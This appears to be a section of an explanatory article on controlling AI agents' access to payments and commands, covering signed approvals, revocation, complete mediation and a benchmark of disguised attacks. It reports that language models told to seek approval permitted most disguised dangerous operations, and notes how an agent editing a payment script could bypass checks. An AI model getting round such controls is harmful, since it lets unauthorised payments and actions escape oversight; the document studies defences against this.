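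The executor may belong to another organisation, such as a bank that checks the company's approvals itself. The bank could still look up each payment on the company's server, but it would need a secure connection so that nobody could fake the answer. The server would also have to be available whenever the bank wanted to pay, and the bank would have no signed approval to produce in a dispute.

A signed approval avoids both problems, because the bank needs only the validator's public key to check it. ASU's mode for separate services works this way. With a MAC, the validator would have to share a secret with every bank, and any of those banks could then forge approvals.

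A signature is most clearly useful when the executor is offline. A company might keep the key that authorises its bank transfers on a computer without a network connection, and carry requests to it on a memory stick. That computer can verify a signature even though it can't look anything up. A MAC would also work if no other machine used the same key.

Working offline makes it harder to withdraw an approval. If the manager cancels the order after the memory stick has left the office, the cancellation cannot reach the offline computer. Subramanian and Sengupta call revocation "extremely hard or even impossible" when the receiver checks everything offline. They prefer an online check in most cases and accept the extra delay. A short expiry time limits the damage, but only if the offline computer has a reliable clock. The computer also has to keep its own record of used approvals.

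Signatures don't replace records in online systems either. AGENTCAP's gateway verifies the signature on each token, then looks up whether anyone has revoked the token and how many uses remain. The sceptic is right whenever the executor can check a trusted record before paying. In such a system, a signature mainly protects against someone who can alter the record, and gives outsiders something to verify.

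### Every route has to pass the check

Neither a lookup nor a signature stops a payment that reaches the bank by a route that bypasses the check. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* includes complete mediation, which rules out such routes, among its design principles. Anderson's requirement that every access go through the reference monitor is the same idea.

Anderson also explains that any program allowed to skip the check becomes part of the security mechanism, so it too must resist tampering and be small enough to test. For example, if a nightly script pays salaries with the same bank token that the executor uses, an agent that can edit the script can pay anyone, however carefully the executor checks invoices.

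Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege had become a staple of security practice, while complete mediation had "failed to thrive". One likely reason is that checking a user once and remembering the answer, as with a token that lasts an hour, is faster than checking every request.

An agent's access to the command line is especially difficult to control. A bank interface may have only a few operations, but a command line gives access to every program on the machine, and there are many ways to write the same command. A gateway that examines only the text may miss some of these versions. In a sandbox, the operating system controls access to files, so the wording of the command matters less.

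### Measuring the parts separately

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* measured how much these layers contribute. Its benchmark has 313 cases: 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 disguised ones, 31 attacks on the approval itself and 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing policy file. The main comparison excludes five disguised commands that could never have run, leaving 117 of them.

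| Configuration | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Normal tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules applied to the command's text | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full set of rules and roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with a hash check before execution | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

All of the improvement against disguised commands came from ordinary access control. The rules produced most of it, and the sandbox produced the final drop from 30.8% to 7.7%. The hash check helped only against attacks on the approval itself, so binding and access control solved different problems.

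The 7.7% comes from a simplified model of the sandbox. In a check with the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 commands that gave a usable result took effect, or 7.6%. The close agreement is partly luck, since the model had predicted a rate of 3.0% for those 66 commands. It had also predicted that five commands in the wider set of 94 would take effect, and none of them was among the five that did.

In a more convincing direct comparison, 88 commands ran both with and without the sandbox. Of these, 45 succeeded only without it, and none succeeded only with it. The sandbox clearly stops many attacks, but the exact rate for the complete system is uncertain.

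Refusing normal tasks is also a drawback. The model's initial figure for these refusals was 20.4%, but this treated some read-only commands as writes. Correcting the error lowered the figure to the 11.1% in the table, which comes from the mismatch between the policy and the sandbox. By another measure, the final system also wrongly allowed 23.0% of actions, which matches 17 of the 74 openly dangerous operations.

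One author wrote both the cases and the system and ran everything on a single Windows computer, so the percentages may not carry over to other systems. But the author finalized the benchmark before testing any version.

### Telling the model to ask first

The simplest alternative is to tell the model to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* gave this instruction to Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, and presented 150 of its cases five times each. It reports that the models permitted 78.1% of dangerous operations and 94.7% of disguised attacks.

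| Decided by | Disguised attacks permitted | Normal tasks not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, told to ask | 53 of 59 | 1 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, told to ask | 56 of 59 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra, told to ask | 59 of 59 | 0 of 30 |
| Rules, hash check and sandbox | 9 of 117 | 6 of 54 |

The paper counts a request for approval as if the action had run, because an agent working alone might approve its own request. A model that obeyed the instruction and asked could therefore count as having permitted the action, so these figures don't measure how often the models ignored the instruction. GPT-6 Astra has the worst score in the table, even though it asked for confirmation in 32.7% of all its calls. The result shows that asking for approval gives little protection if nobody independent has to answer the request.

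The models were also inconsistent. Even at the most predictable setting, all five answers to the same case matched in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model. Each decision cost 22 cents on average, while the fixed rules had no model costs and always gave the same answer to the same request.

### Revocation and keys

With an access control list, an administrator withdraws a permission by deleting one entry, and the change applies at the next check. Withdrawing a capability is harder because its holder may have passed it on. The owner can route every use through an intermediary and disable it to withdraw the capability, but then the capability works only while the intermediary is available.

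Keys need maintenance as well. If someone steals the validator's signing key, they can issue approvals until the company replaces the public key in every executor. SUDP has more keys to manage. Changing the key that encrypts a stored bank token doesn't change the token, so an earlier copy of the token works until the bank cancels it. The custodian also has to save the newly encrypted data before deleting the old, because a crash after deleting the old data first could make the token unrecoverable. Losing a manager's only device could do the same, so the manager should register a second one.

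A company can combine several of these approaches, for example by using a role to limit which payments the agent may propose and requiring a stored approval for each payment. Every approach in the table needs complete mediation.

| Approach | What it gives | What it needs | How to revoke it | Keys and other costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control list or role | Control over who may use the account | Reliable logins | Delete the entry | No approval keys, but the agent can misuse everything it may do |
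| OAuth bearer token | Access to another company's service | An agent that keeps the token secret | Wait for expiry, or have the service check with the issuer | The issuer's keys; a stolen token works for the thief |
| Rich Authorization Request approved through CIBA | A person's consent to stated details | An honest description and a service that enforces it | As for a bearer token | The issuer's keys, a registered device and a wait for the person |
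| Signed capability | A narrow permission that an agent can pass on | Rules for every tool and a record of uses | Short lifetime, or an online check | The issuer's key, and keys for agents that delegate |
| Stored approval with a lookup | Permission for one exact action | A trusted record that the executor can reach | Change the record | No signing keys, but little proof for outsiders |
| Signed approval | Permission for one exact action, which others can verify | A canonical encoding and a record of used approvals | Short lifetime, or an online check | The validator's key, and a new approval for each action |
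| SUDP | Use of a secret that the agent never holds | A custodian and the user's device | Let the permission expire, or cancel the secret at the service | Several layers of keys, regular replacement and a spare device |
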